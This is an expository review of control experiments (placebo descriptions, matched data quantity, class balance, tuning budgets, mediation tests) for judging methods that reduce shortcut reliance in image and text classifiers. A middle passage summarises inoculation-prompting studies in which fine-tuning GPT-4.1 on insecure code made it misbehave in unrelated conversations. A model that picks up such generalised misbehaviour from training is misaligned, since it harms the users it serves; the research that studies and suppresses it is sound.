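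Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work as regularization. Every variant fits the training data less well, which weakens the model's learned tendency to give the most common answer. This raises accuracy on VQA-CPv2, where the most common answers change between training and test. On VQAv2, where they don't change, accuracy fell from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 62.6%. The breakdown by type of answer supports their account. On VQA-CPv2, HINT with relevant regions raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2% on yes/no questions, where "no" is more common in training and "yes" is more common in the test set. Accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions about numbers and from 47.2% to 47.5% on all others.

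Calling this effect "regularization" does little to explain it. If the penalty without regions has the same weight as the ordinary loss and covers all the training data, the total loss is lowest when every answer's score is halved, which leaves the top answer unchanged. Yet this version still reached 48.2%, so the gain presumably comes from how the penalty disturbs fine-tuning before the model converges.

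Equal test accuracy doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, so they also counted how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same question. Two unrelated models with 48% accuracy would agree about half the time by this measure. HINT trained on relevant regions agreed with its placebo versions on 90% to 92% of questions, and with the original model on 84%. The HINT versions therefore succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, but they aren't interchangeable, since the placebos agreed with one another more often, on 94% to 97%. Significance tests found no difference in accuracy between the versions, but that doesn't establish that they are equally accurate.

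For SCR, two opposite differences offset each other in the overall figures. Accuracy on yes/no questions was 70.3% with relevant regions and 74.7% with random ones. On questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, it was 48.0% with relevant regions and 45.1% with random ones. Relevant guidance may therefore have helped on questions that are harder to answer by guessing the usual answer, but with a smaller incidental gain on yes/no questions.

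HINT and SCR also did better with relevant regions on a direct measure of grounding, meaning whether the model bases its answer on the right part of the image. Among the correct answers, Shrestha and colleagues counted how often the region that most influenced the answer was not among the three most relevant. With relevant regions, the rate was 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR. Both rates were lower than for the placebo versions of each method, but still a large majority. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores was 0.10 for HINT with relevant regions, 0.05 to 0.06 with random ones, and 0.01 for the original model. For SCR, the correlation was unexpectedly higher with irrelevant regions (0.06) than with relevant ones (0.03).

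The human guidance slightly changed HINT models' visual grounding, but the change did not show up in overall accuracy. A researcher who compared HINT with the placebo only on accuracy might conclude that the content of the guidance had no effect. If they compared only grounding, they might conclude that the method worked as intended and credit the improved grounding with an eight-point accuracy gain that random regions produced just as well.

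### Did flawed inputs hide the benefit of grounding?

The result does not hold for every method of this kind. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained UpDn to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, to be uncertain when it saw only unmarked regions, and to give unmarked regions little influence. On a test set of computer-generated scenes with shifted answers, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8%, but it fell to 33.3% when the marked regions were random. They found the same pattern on two datasets of natural images.

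Here A_d − A_p is 10.5 points, more than the whole gain over standard training, because the placebo lowered accuracy. Presumably, random marks teach the model to be uncertain when it sees the objects it needs. Subtracting a harmful placebo overstates the benefit of the description, so comparing with standard training is safer in such cases. Comparing with a good method that uses no guidance is safer still. Ying and colleagues also trained models to answer with random regions hidden, which reached 39.1%, and training with human guidance scored 4.7 points higher.

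Reich and Schultz (2024) offer a more direct challenge in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, arguing that earlier experiments gave grounding little chance to help. Instead of the image itself, these models receive a list of objects from a detector, which misses some objects and misidentifies others. On GQA, a dataset of questions generated from detailed annotations of each scene, only about 30% of training questions and 26% of shifted test questions came with all the information needed to answer them. The guidance was also faulty, because a detected object is usually marked as relevant if it overlaps with the right place in the image, even if the detector misidentified it. This method marked 5.4 objects per question, and on average fewer than half of them had the right content.

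They therefore added the missing objects to the training inputs and corrected the misidentified ones. They then marked objects as relevant either by location alone or by location and content together, and tested on questions whose inputs contained everything needed. The table gives the change in accuracy on shifted test questions of this kind, compared with an unguided UpDn model trained on the same inputs:

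| Method | Original inputs, matched by location | Corrected inputs, matched by location | Corrected inputs, matched by content too |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | −1.1 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| AttAlign | −0.7 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +3.9 | +6.3 |

AttAlign trains the model's attention weights to match the human scores. The two right-hand columns are the closest the paper comes to a placebo comparison, because they differ only in the accuracy of the guidance. More accurate guidance helped all four methods, though it helped HINT and SCR by less than a point. On the same test questions, correcting the training inputs raised the unguided model's accuracy from 55.9% to 62.5%, a larger gain than any of the methods produced.

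Other results are less favourable. With LXMERT, a more powerful model, HINT lowered accuracy by 2.2 points even under the corrected conditions, and SCR raised it by 0.1. On VQA-HAT, whose questions rely more on common sense, Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit. VisFIS raised the share of well-grounded questions there from 8.4% to 18.7%, but accuracy on the shifted questions stayed at 28.6%. Reich and Schultz note that VQA-HAT has much sparser annotations, which makes the corrected conditions hard to create.

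These experiments are good evidence that accurate guidance can help when the input contains what it refers to. They also suggest that relevant and random regions may have done equally well in 2020 because many of the supposedly relevant regions were wrong. When a correction does no better than its placebo, the description may have been good but badly translated into training data. But faulty guidance cannot explain why random regions raised accuracy by eight points. Reich and Schultz used a different dataset and had no random arm, so the finding about HINT and SCR on VQA-CPv2 still stands, but it no longer justifies the broader conclusion that this kind of guidance is useless.

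Accuracy on VQA-CPv2 will also change little when grounding improves, because models can often answer correctly without good grounding. In a separate paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that UpDn answered 14% of the benchmark's questions correctly with good grounding and 36% correctly with bad grounding. This weakens the null result as evidence about grounding, and it equally weakens the original inference from higher accuracy to better grounding.

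### Wrong descriptions in recent corrections

Work from 2026 includes a random-label placebo for reweighting. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, used an image-generation model to break images into separate visual concepts, picked out those that a biased classifier responded to most, and turned them into group labels for group DRO. They then trained the same system, with the same settings, on random labels and on the true ones. Worst-group accuracies were:

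| Dataset | Standard training | Random labels | Discovered labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.0% | 75.3% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 67.4% | 68.5% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| Coloured digits | 9.4% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 92.8% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhao and colleagues found that random labels did about as well as standard training, so almost none of the gain from the real labels was generic. The CelebA result is a little surprising because Seo and Han closed most of the gap there by rescaling the classes alone, and group DRO with random labels can still give more weight to a class with a higher loss. Perhaps Zhao and colleagues' standard-trained model left less to gain, since it started at 67.4% and Seo and Han's started at 34.5%. Zhao and colleagues took their labels from image concepts, not words, so the experiment shows that correct groups matter but doesn't test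 whether a description can supply them.

Placebo controls with the wrong description are easier to find in research on inoculation prompting, a method used when training data would teach a language model an unwanted habit. The method adds an instruction that describes or requests the habit to each training prompt, then removes the instruction at test time. The idea is that if the instruction already accounts for the habit, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general.

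*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of control on a shortcut in restaurant reviews. In the training set, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a sentiment of 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and all others had 2 or less. The test set reversed the association. One instruction said that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment, and its best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Two placebos replaced "ambiance" with "food" or "shoe size" in the same sentence, and both did much worse. The comparison is tightly controlled because the reviews, the labels and all but a word or two of the instruction were identical. Food is a real topic of restaurant reviews and shoe size is not, so the placebos cover both a wrong description and an irrelevant one.

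However, when Wichers and colleagues gave both models a prompt that invoked the ambiance rule, the corrected model was less accurate than the uncorrected one, which they interpreted as greater reliance on the shortcut. The right description had made the model use the shortcut less under ordinary prompts but had not removed it.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper on the same technique, tested a placebo that closely resembled the real description. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which tends to make models behave badly in unrelated conversations as well. An instruction mentioning that the code often contains subtle errors prevented most of this unrelated misbehaviour. Neither a similar instruction about writing code for users that didn't mention errors nor a meaningless string did so. The abstract of *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment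 Pretraining* likewise reports that accurate prompts reduced such misbehaviour more than placebo prompts did.

However, irrelevant prompts sometimes have an effect. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven experiments from the two 2025 papers, adding irrelevant prompts such as a remark that honey never spoils. These prompts suppressed some of the trained behaviour strongly in one experiment and moderately in four. They had the opposite effect in another, and the last was inconclusive. In a few cases, an irrelevant prompt worked as well as the real one. Their explanation is that a model can learn to show a behaviour only when a particular piece of text is present, so removing any fixed text before the test will hide some of what the model learned.

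Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of paraphrases should weaken this effect. In most of the experiments, it restored wanted behaviour that the fixed prompt had suppressed, but it often restored the unwanted behaviour too. The evidence is rough because each data point comes from one training run and the models were weaker than GPT-4.1. Riché and Warncke still think that inoculation mostly works through its content when it works well. But they found that one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced the spread of misbehaviour from insecure code, where Tan and colleagues' placebos had failed. Since a placebo result from one model or prompt doesn't reliably predict the result for another, Riché and Warncke recommend including irrelevant prompts as a routine baseline.

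None of these experiments gives a wrong verbal description to a system that reweights or augments a classifier's training data. Ravuru and Srivastava come closest. They found that debiasing on features the model did not use changed little. Because these papers were found by searching for placebo arms, they can't be used to estimate how common such arms are, but even among them this combination is rare. A placebo run would be easy to add to a pipeline such as LADDER's. It would replace the language model's hypotheses with wrong ones and leave every later step unchanged.

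## Controls that match the amount of data, class balance and tuning

A placebo run shows how much of a gain would have come without the right description, but it doesn't separate the effects of the other things the correction changed. To measure those effects, researchers apply each change to the baseline on its own. If a correction adds 5,000 images and raises accuracy by ten points, and adding 5,000 ordinary images raises it by seven, the description can account for only three of the ten points.

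### The number of examples

Some of the clearest evidence on quantity comes from text. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues had crowdworkers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection built for the same task as MNLI. The workers changed each pair as little as possible while changing its correct label. Such edits alter the evidence for the label and leave any shortcut in place, so the shortcut turns up with more than one label and the model should learn to ignore it. (The counterfactual pairs that measure reliance work the other way round: they change the shortcut and keep the evidence.)

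Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, asked whether these edits did more than enlarge the training set. They trained RoBERTa on three sets:

- 8,300 examples, made up of 1,700 original "seed" pairs and their edited versions
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn at random five times over
- the 1,700 seed pairs alone.

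The researchers trained 20 models on each set, choosing the settings at random from the same short list. They tested the models on MNLI, whose sentences come from more varied sources than SNLI's scene descriptions. Training on the edited set gave a higher median accuracy than training on the seeds alone, but no higher than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. If the researchers had compared the edited set only with the seeds, they would have credited the edits with the whole improvement.

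Huang and colleagues also counted the distinct word sequences in each training set:

| Length of sequence | Ordinary, 8,300 | Edited, 8,300 | Seeds, 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| 2 words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| 3 words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| 4 words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The edits roughly doubled the number of four-word sequences in the seeds, which may be why they helped at all. But an edited sentence repeats most of the original, so each edit added only about three new four-word sequences. Another ordinary pair would have added about six, assuming the seeds are typical of SNLI. The edited set still matched the ordinary one on MNLI with about 70% as many of the longer sequences, so each new sequence in it arguably helped more.

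MNLI is a weak test of whether the edits removed a shortcut, however. It was collected in much the same way as SNLI, and negation words are associated with contradiction in both datasets, so a model that stopped relying on negation might gain little accuracy on MNLI or even lose some. A more direct test appends "and false is not true" to the second sentence of every pair, which adds a negation without changing the correct label. On this test, the model trained on edited pairs did worse than both other models, including the one trained on the seeds alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened a link between negation and contradiction that the seeds already contained. This could easily happen by accident, because inserting a "not" is often the quickest way to turn a sentence into a contradiction.

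It can also be fair to compare datasets that cost the same to collect, even if their sizes differ, because a fixed budget buys more of whichever kind of example is cheaper. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, collected minimal edits for BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. By Huang and colleagues' account, the edits helped when added to the existing data. When an edit cost as much as a new question and the total size was fixed, a set that was half edits did no better than a set of ordinary questions, and sometimes did worse. Edits could still be the better choice if they were much cheaper. Huang and colleagues doubt that they are for natural language inference, since crowdworkers seem to take about as long to edit an example as to write one.

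The same reasoning applies to corrections that generate their examples, where most of the cost of each example is for computing time. Someone deciding how to spend a budget should compare arms of equal cost, but arms of equal size are better for learning whether the description mattered.

### Variety, and the features that edits leave alone

Adding examples that all vary in the same way may also do harm. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the method's disappointing results to how few features the edits change. A model trained on the edited examples can learn to use those features and neglect other legitimate ones.

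A small example shows how. Suppose a film review contains two pieces of legitimate evidence, c₁ and c₂, and a shortcut s. Each is +1 or −1, and in the original data all three agree with the sentiment y. An editor reverses the sentiment by changing c₁ alone, so each original review gains a partner:

| | c₁ | c₂ | s | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Edited | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

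In the combined data, the shortcut s appears equally often with each label, so it no longer predicts the label, but neither does c₂. If c₁ is "wonderful acting" and c₂ is "I have watched it three times", the model learns that watching a film three times is unrelated to whether the reviewer liked it. The model loses some legitimate evidence along with the shortcut, so its accuracy on new kinds of reviews could rise or fall.

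A control for variety has the same number of examples as the corrected set and a similar spread of content, but the researcher chooses what to vary without using the description. For text, the researcher can draw ordinary examples until they contain as many distinct word sequences as the corrected set. In Huang and colleagues' study, this would take fewer than 8,300 ordinary pairs, since 8,300 already contain more variety than the edited set. Images have no equally simple count, but the spread of their CLIP representations might work as a measure.

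### Gains that survive a fixed total

Other experiments hold the number of examples fixed and still find a benefit. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed much larger edits to film reviews. The method extracts phrases about the content of a review, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A language model fine-tuned only on text of the opposite sentiment then writes a new review that must include those phrases.

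Their main comparison is confounded because the new reviews enlarged the training set from 8,173 examples to as many as 15,437. They therefore repeated it with every training set cut to 8,173 examples, of which 2,203 were counterfactuals. The table gives accuracies averaged over 30 random seeds. The loose rewrites kept the original review's opening words as long as those words were neutral, and the antonym swaps come from an earlier automatic method.

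| Test set | No counterfactuals | Antonym swaps | Loose rewrites | Human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| IMDB, edited by experts | 86.9% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 90.3% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Twitter | 77.9% | 77.6% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| Yelp | 94.7% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 94.5% |
| Amazon | 90.4% | 91.0% | 91.9% | 91.9% |

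Howard and colleagues tested significance only against other automatic methods, not against training without counterfactuals. Judging by the variation between seeds, the rewrites' gains on Amazon and SST-2 are real, the gain on Twitter is borderline, and there is no gain on Yelp. Human edits also beat the same amount of ordinary data on most of these tests, which they did not do in Huang and colleagues' experiment. So minimal edits failed in natural language inference, but they do not fail on every task.

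Holding the dataset size fixed does not show where the gain came from, because the rewrites also add text from another source. Howard and colleagues' language models had been fine-tuned on SST-2, including its test portion, so the rewrites may have picked up some of its style. In a comparison that partly addresses this, the same models wrote reviews freely from the first word of the original, without having to include its phrases. The classifier trained on these reviews did clearly worse than the one trained on the rewrites on every test set except ordinary IMDB. Staying close to the original therefore improved results beyond what the generator alone achieved.

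Howard and colleagues read a sample of 50 rewrites and found that only about half had changed sentiment as intended. If half of the rewrites carry the wrong label, showing the shortcut with the opposite label can hardly be the only reason they help, and some of the benefit may be regularization. Label quality also varies widely between generators. In *CREST*, Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) used a separate classifier to check generated film reviews, and the share with the intended sentiment ranged from 28% for one earlier method to 93% for theirs. An equal-size comparison between two generators should report this share for both, or filter both sets with the same classifier.

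### Generic images in place of described ones

The simplest equal-size control for images replaces those that fit the description with others of the same class. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, used one to evaluate AdaVision, a tool for finding failures. A user types a description, and CLIP retrieves matching images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. The user marks the ones that the classifier gets wrong, and the search moves towards similar images. One user found this way that a classifier tended to predict "microwave" for images containing a kitchen countertop.

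Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier, a large ViT-H/14 model, on 600 images, with 20 for each of 30 descriptions. The descriptions covered six kinds of object, such as bananas and brooms. The control used 600 images from the same collection, retrieved with phrases like "an image of a banana".

| Test images | Before | Generic images | Described failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described situations, from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
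| Described situations, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| The six objects in five unusual test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Contrasting situations, such as a microwave in a kitchen | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |

Without the control, the described images would get credit for the full 18.6-point gain on new images from LAION-5B. Generic images account for 9.9 of those points, and for about two-thirds of the gain on the unusual test sets. The row of contrasting situations tests whether the model improved by, for example, calling everything on a countertop a banana. That would have lowered accuracy on microwaves, but accuracy did not fall.

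The remaining 8.7 points still combine the effect of the description with the effect of image difficulty. ViT-H/14 failed on about 28% of images that fitted the descriptions but only 1.3% of generic ones, so the generic set contained few mistakes for it to learn from. A stricter control would use 600 pictures that the model gets wrong, showing the same six objects but collected without a description. At a failure rate of 1.3%, finding them would require screening about 45,000 pictures. The description may be most useful as a quick way to find such images, whether or not it identifies why the model fails on them.

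### Generated images, retrieved images and standard augmentation

*Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) compared more sources of images. Its method, ALIA, captions the training images and has GPT-4 condense the captions into fewer than ten settings, such as "perched on a fence". An image editor then changes the training images to show those settings, and a filter discards edits that changed too little or spoiled the object. Because the descriptions cover the whole dataset rather than the classifier's failures, ALIA is more a test of using language to add variety than of using it to diagnose those failures.

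The comparison arms added real photographs, or images generated from a generic prompt, in the same number per class as ALIA's. Two more arms used standard augmentation: CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, and RandAugment, which applies random distortions. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, the results were:

| Training data | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| Original images | 69.2% |
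| With CutMix | 69.2% |
| With images from a generic prompt | 70.6% |
| With ALIA | 72.2% |
| With RandAugment | 72.9% |
| With more real photographs | 73.8% |

ALIA beat the generated images, but random distortions that need no language model did slightly better than ALIA. Dunlap and colleagues report in the code repository that they had to rerun experiments after finding a bug in how they saved models. In the reruns, standard augmentation outperformed ALIA on CUB, and images from a generic prompt outperformed it on an aircraft dataset with one type of network. Differences of this size evidently depend a good deal on training details.

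The version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background is a closer test than CUB, which has no planted shortcut. Dunlap and colleagues ran the image editor on the same photographs with a generic prompt and then with ALIA's descriptions. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 63.6% with the generic prompt and 70.2% with the descriptions. On CUB, the same change raised accuracy by only 0.2 points (from 71.0% to 71.3%, after rounding). The descriptions helped more on the dataset with a background shortcut, as one would expect if their content mattered. Filtering added another 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CUB, so comparing the full method with unfiltered generic edits would have overstated the benefit of the descriptions, especially on CUB.

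Even real photographs can be an unfair control. On a wildlife dataset, ALIA reached 84.9%, compared with 74.1% for the same number of real images. But Dunlap and colleagues had taken ALIA's descriptions from photographs of the test locations without animals, while the real images came from other places. Every arm of the comparison should have the same information about the test conditions.

The choice of a common size can also favor one method. On CUB, adding ALIA's images raised accuracy up to about 1,000 images and lowered it after that. Images from a generic prompt began to lower accuracy almost at once, and with 2,000 of them the model did worse than with none. The main comparison used 1,000, which was also ALIA's best size. Testing several sizes, or tuning the size separately for each method up to a common limit, avoids this problem.

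A generator also draws on the images it was trained on, and a researcher can use those images directly. *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation* (Burg et al., 2023) compared several ways of generating extra training images with a simple search of the generator's own training data. The retrieved images produced better classifiers than the generated ones, even when the generator had been adapted to the target dataset. The paper tested ordinary accuracy, not reliance on shortcuts, but the retrieval control is easy to add to a shortcut study. A researcher can give the same description to an image search and to a generator. If both work equally well, the generator adds nothing beyond its training images. If images retrieved by class name alone also work as well, the description was unnecessary. Sometimes the search will find very few images, as it would for gulls in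 bamboo forests, and in those cases generation has an advantage over retrieval.

### Resampled real images against synthetic ones

SAGE finds its groups by clustering images and uses no descriptions, but Luo and colleagues ran a useful series of equal-size arms. Each one added 4,795 generated images to Waterbirds, as many as the original training set holds, and trained a classifier the standard way:

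| Added images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Unadapted generator, class name only | 70.5% |
| Generator adapted to Waterbirds, clusters in original proportions | 75.6% |
| Same generator, clusters equally common | 76.1% |
| Same generator, rare clusters favoured | 77.5% |

Doubling the data with generic images lowered accuracy, so quantity alone does not explain the 4.3-point gain. Adding images from the adapted generator in the original cluster proportions produced 2.4 of those points, so less than half of the gain depended on favouring rare clusters. This split is uncertain because results from standard training had a standard deviation of 4.2 points between runs, about as large as the whole gain.

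For retraining the last layer, Luo and colleagues compared generated images with resampled training images. They used the same clusters and the same number of images from each, and averaged over three runs. Worst-group accuracies were:

| Images for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled training images | 80.8% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| Generated images | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |

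MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which the surroundings predict the animal. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, since cutting a large cluster down to a few images can leave an unrepresentative sample. The difference could also arise because the network had already trained on the resampled images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that images the network has already seen work less well for retraining the last layer. Held-out real images, balanced by their true groups, test this explanation. On Waterbirds, retraining on them reached 89.7%, better than with any number of generated images that Luo and colleagues tried. Synthetic images may therefore help, at least on Waterbirds, mostly because they are new to the network.

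On CelebA, the held-out real images reached only 62.8% with a simplified version of DFR, which left out the repeated draws and the penalty that encourages dropping features. The original version reaches 88.3%, so the low score is weak evidence that synthetic images give a large benefit. Both arms used the simplified version, but averaging over repeated draws reduces the effect of chance, so leaving it out hurts real images more. The control needs the best version of the competing method as well as the same number of images.

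### Class balance

Reweighting adds no images, and its main confound is the balance between classes. The control equalizes the classes and ignores the groups. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared class balancing with group balancing in two forms. Resampling draws from rare classes or groups more often during training. Subsampling throws away images until all classes or groups are as small as the smallest. They gave every method the same search over 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and found these worst-group accuracies:

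| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Classes resampled | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Groups resampled | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Classes subsampled | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Groups subsampled | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

With resampling, balancing the classes alone produced about 70% of the gain from balancing groups on CelebA and almost 60% on CivilComments, but much less on Waterbirds. MNLI serves as a check because its three classes are already equal in size, so balancing them should change nothing. The gain there was 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs. A study of CelebA that compared group balancing only with standard training would have attributed the whole gain to balancing groups, when most of it could be had by balancing classes.

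The subsampling results are better evidence that groups matter. On Waterbirds, equalising the groups leaves 4 × 56 = 224 training images, while equalising the classes leaves 2 × 1,113 = 2,226. Group subsampling scored 6.7 points higher with a tenth of the data. Class balance cannot explain the advantage because it is the same in both sets, and neither can the amount of data, because class subsampling had more. Group subsampling used the true groups, so a language description could give a similar benefit only if it sorted the images about as accurately. A control that shuffled the group labels within each class before subsampling would match the amount of data as well as the class balance.

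Augmentation can unintentionally change class balance, so it's worth counting the classes before and after. In Dunlap and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, waterbirds made up 23% of the images both before and after the additions, so a change in class balance can't explain ALIA's gain there. If the proportions shift, the control should add ordinary images until its class proportions match those of the augmented data.

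### Training steps and tuning

With 300 passes and batches of 128, doubling the Waterbirds training set raises the number of updates from about 11,200 to 22,500. Halving the passes would equalize the updates, but the model would then train on each original image half as often. No single baseline can match the correction in both passes and updates, so a careful study includes one baseline for each.

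Huang and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes through every training set. At the same batch size, a model trained on the 1,700 seeds therefore received about a fifth as many updates as one trained on a larger set, so longer training may explain part of the edited set's advantage over the seeds. A comparison between their two sets of 8,300 avoids this problem. Longer training also can't explain the advantage of group subsampling in Idrissi and colleagues' study, because with the same number of passes, its 224 images gave it far fewer updates than the methods it beat.

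Tuning also needs a matched control, because the best of many attempts tends to look better than the best of a few. Suppose trained models differ by chance with a standard deviation of two points, and the same differences appear in both validation and test accuracy. If the differences are normally distributed, the best of 5 models will be about 2.3 points above average and the best of 50 about 4.5. A method that tries 50 settings would then beat an equally good method that tries 5 by more than two points.

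The effect on published baselines can be much larger. Standard training on Waterbirds reached 85.5% when Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings and chose among them by worst-group accuracy. SAGE's full result of 89.5% is 16.3 points above Luo and colleagues' own baseline of 73.2%, but only 4.0 points above this one. The second comparison is unfair to SAGE, which uses no group labels, while Idrissi and colleagues needed them to choose their settings. A fair baseline would be tuned with the same number of attempts as SAGE, and its settings would be chosen using the same information.

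Papers do not always describe their tuning clearly. Dunlap and colleagues say in their main text that they searched over learning rates and weight penalties for each method. Their appendix says they tuned only the baseline and reused its settings for every method, which would favour the baseline. They also chose the editor's settings by looking at sample images for several values, a tuning step that standard training does not have. An experimenter can keep the comparison fair by giving each arm the same total tuning budget, which includes any attempts at writing prompts or adjusting filters.

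### Arms for a complete study

The ingredients overlap, since more examples usually also bring more updates and more variety. Adding up the gains from separate controls can therefore count the same effect twice. It is safer to build the arms cumulatively, with each arm adding one ingredient to the previous one. Every arm needs several random seeds, and measuring both accuracy and reliance on the shortcut in each arm shows which ingredient lowered that reliance. The last column of the table below gives what remains of the comparison after subtracting an arm's accuracy from the correction's.

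| Arm | What it shares with the correction | What the subtraction removes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, fully tuned | Number of attempts and rule for choosing among them | The benefit of tuning |
| Longer standard training | Number of updates | The benefit of further training |
| Class balancing alone | Class proportions | The benefit of predicting rare classes more often |
| More ordinary examples | Number of examples | The benefit of quantity |
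| Generic examples from the same generator or image search | Number, source and filtering of examples | Knowledge that the outside source brings in |
| Varied or difficult examples chosen without the description | Spread of content or failure rate | The benefit of variety or of practice on hard cases |
| Placebo description | The whole procedure | All generic benefits together |
| True group labels, for reweighting | Retraining method | Everything except the cost of sorting examples wrongly |

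## Testing whether the drop in reliance caused the gain

Suppose a correction beats all of these controls, lowering reliance on the background more than a placebo does and raising worst-group accuracy more than any matched arm. The drop in reliance still may not have caused the gain in accuracy, because the description could have produced the two effects separately. For example, prompts for waterbirds in forests might break the link between bird and background while also supplying unusually clear pictures of birds, and the clear pictures might explain the whole gain.

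### Mediation

A cause acts through a mediator when it changes some intermediate quantity and that change produces the outcome. For example, a drug might prevent strokes by lowering blood pressure, in which case blood pressure is the mediator, or it might prevent them in some other way. Here the correction is the cause, reliance is the possible mediator and accuracy is the outcome. In the simplest case, let a be the amount by which the correction lowers reliance, b the accuracy gained per unit of reliance removed, and c whatever the correction adds by other routes. Then

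gain in accuracy = a × b + c.

Testing the correction alone gives the total gain and a, but it can't separate b from c. One could try to estimate b by checking whether models with lower reliance are more accurate, but that works only if nothing else affects both reliance and accuracy. If longer training lowered reliance and improved bird recognition, b would look large even if it were zero. Assigning the correction to training runs at random doesn't solve this, because reliance still varies for reasons nobody controls.

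A more direct test is to lower reliance with a different method and check whether accuracy also rises. Suppose the correction cuts reliance from 0.6 to 0.2 and adds 20 points of accuracy. If the drop in reliance caused the whole gain, b is 50 points per unit of reliance, and another method that cuts reliance from 0.6 to 0.3 should add about 15 points. If it adds nothing, the drop in reliance probably didn't cause the original gain, unless the new method also did damage that cancelled the benefit. The reverse test is to keep the correction's other ingredients but leave reliance high, and check whether accuracy still rises.

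### Stylized images and shape bias

The best-known test of this kind comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). It used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that matched the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional neural network (CNN).

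Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which mostly preserves the outlines of objects but makes texture a poor guide to the class. Training on these stylized images raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. The network also became more robust to almost every kind of distortion they tried, apart from blurring, although it had not trained on any of them. They presented this robustness as an advantage of recognizing objects by shape. But they also suggested using stylized images as data augmentation, and the augmentation itself is a rival explanation for the robustness.

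Texture isn't strictly a shortcut, since fur is legitimate evidence of a cat. But the inference is the same as in a shortcut study, because a retrained model relied less on a named feature and did better on hard images.

### Raising shape bias by another route

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, looked for other ways to raise shape bias. Their main alternative was to train on edge maps, which are black-and-white images of an object's contours without texture. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and 25,784 training images from 20 ImageNet classes. The baseline network trained for 100 passes on ordinary photographs. Each of the others trained for 75 passes on one special type of image, then 75 more on a mixture that included ordinary photographs.

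The table below gives decisions on 100 images with conflicting shape and texture, the resulting shape bias, and average accuracy over 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost.

| Training images | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
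| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps superimposed on photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

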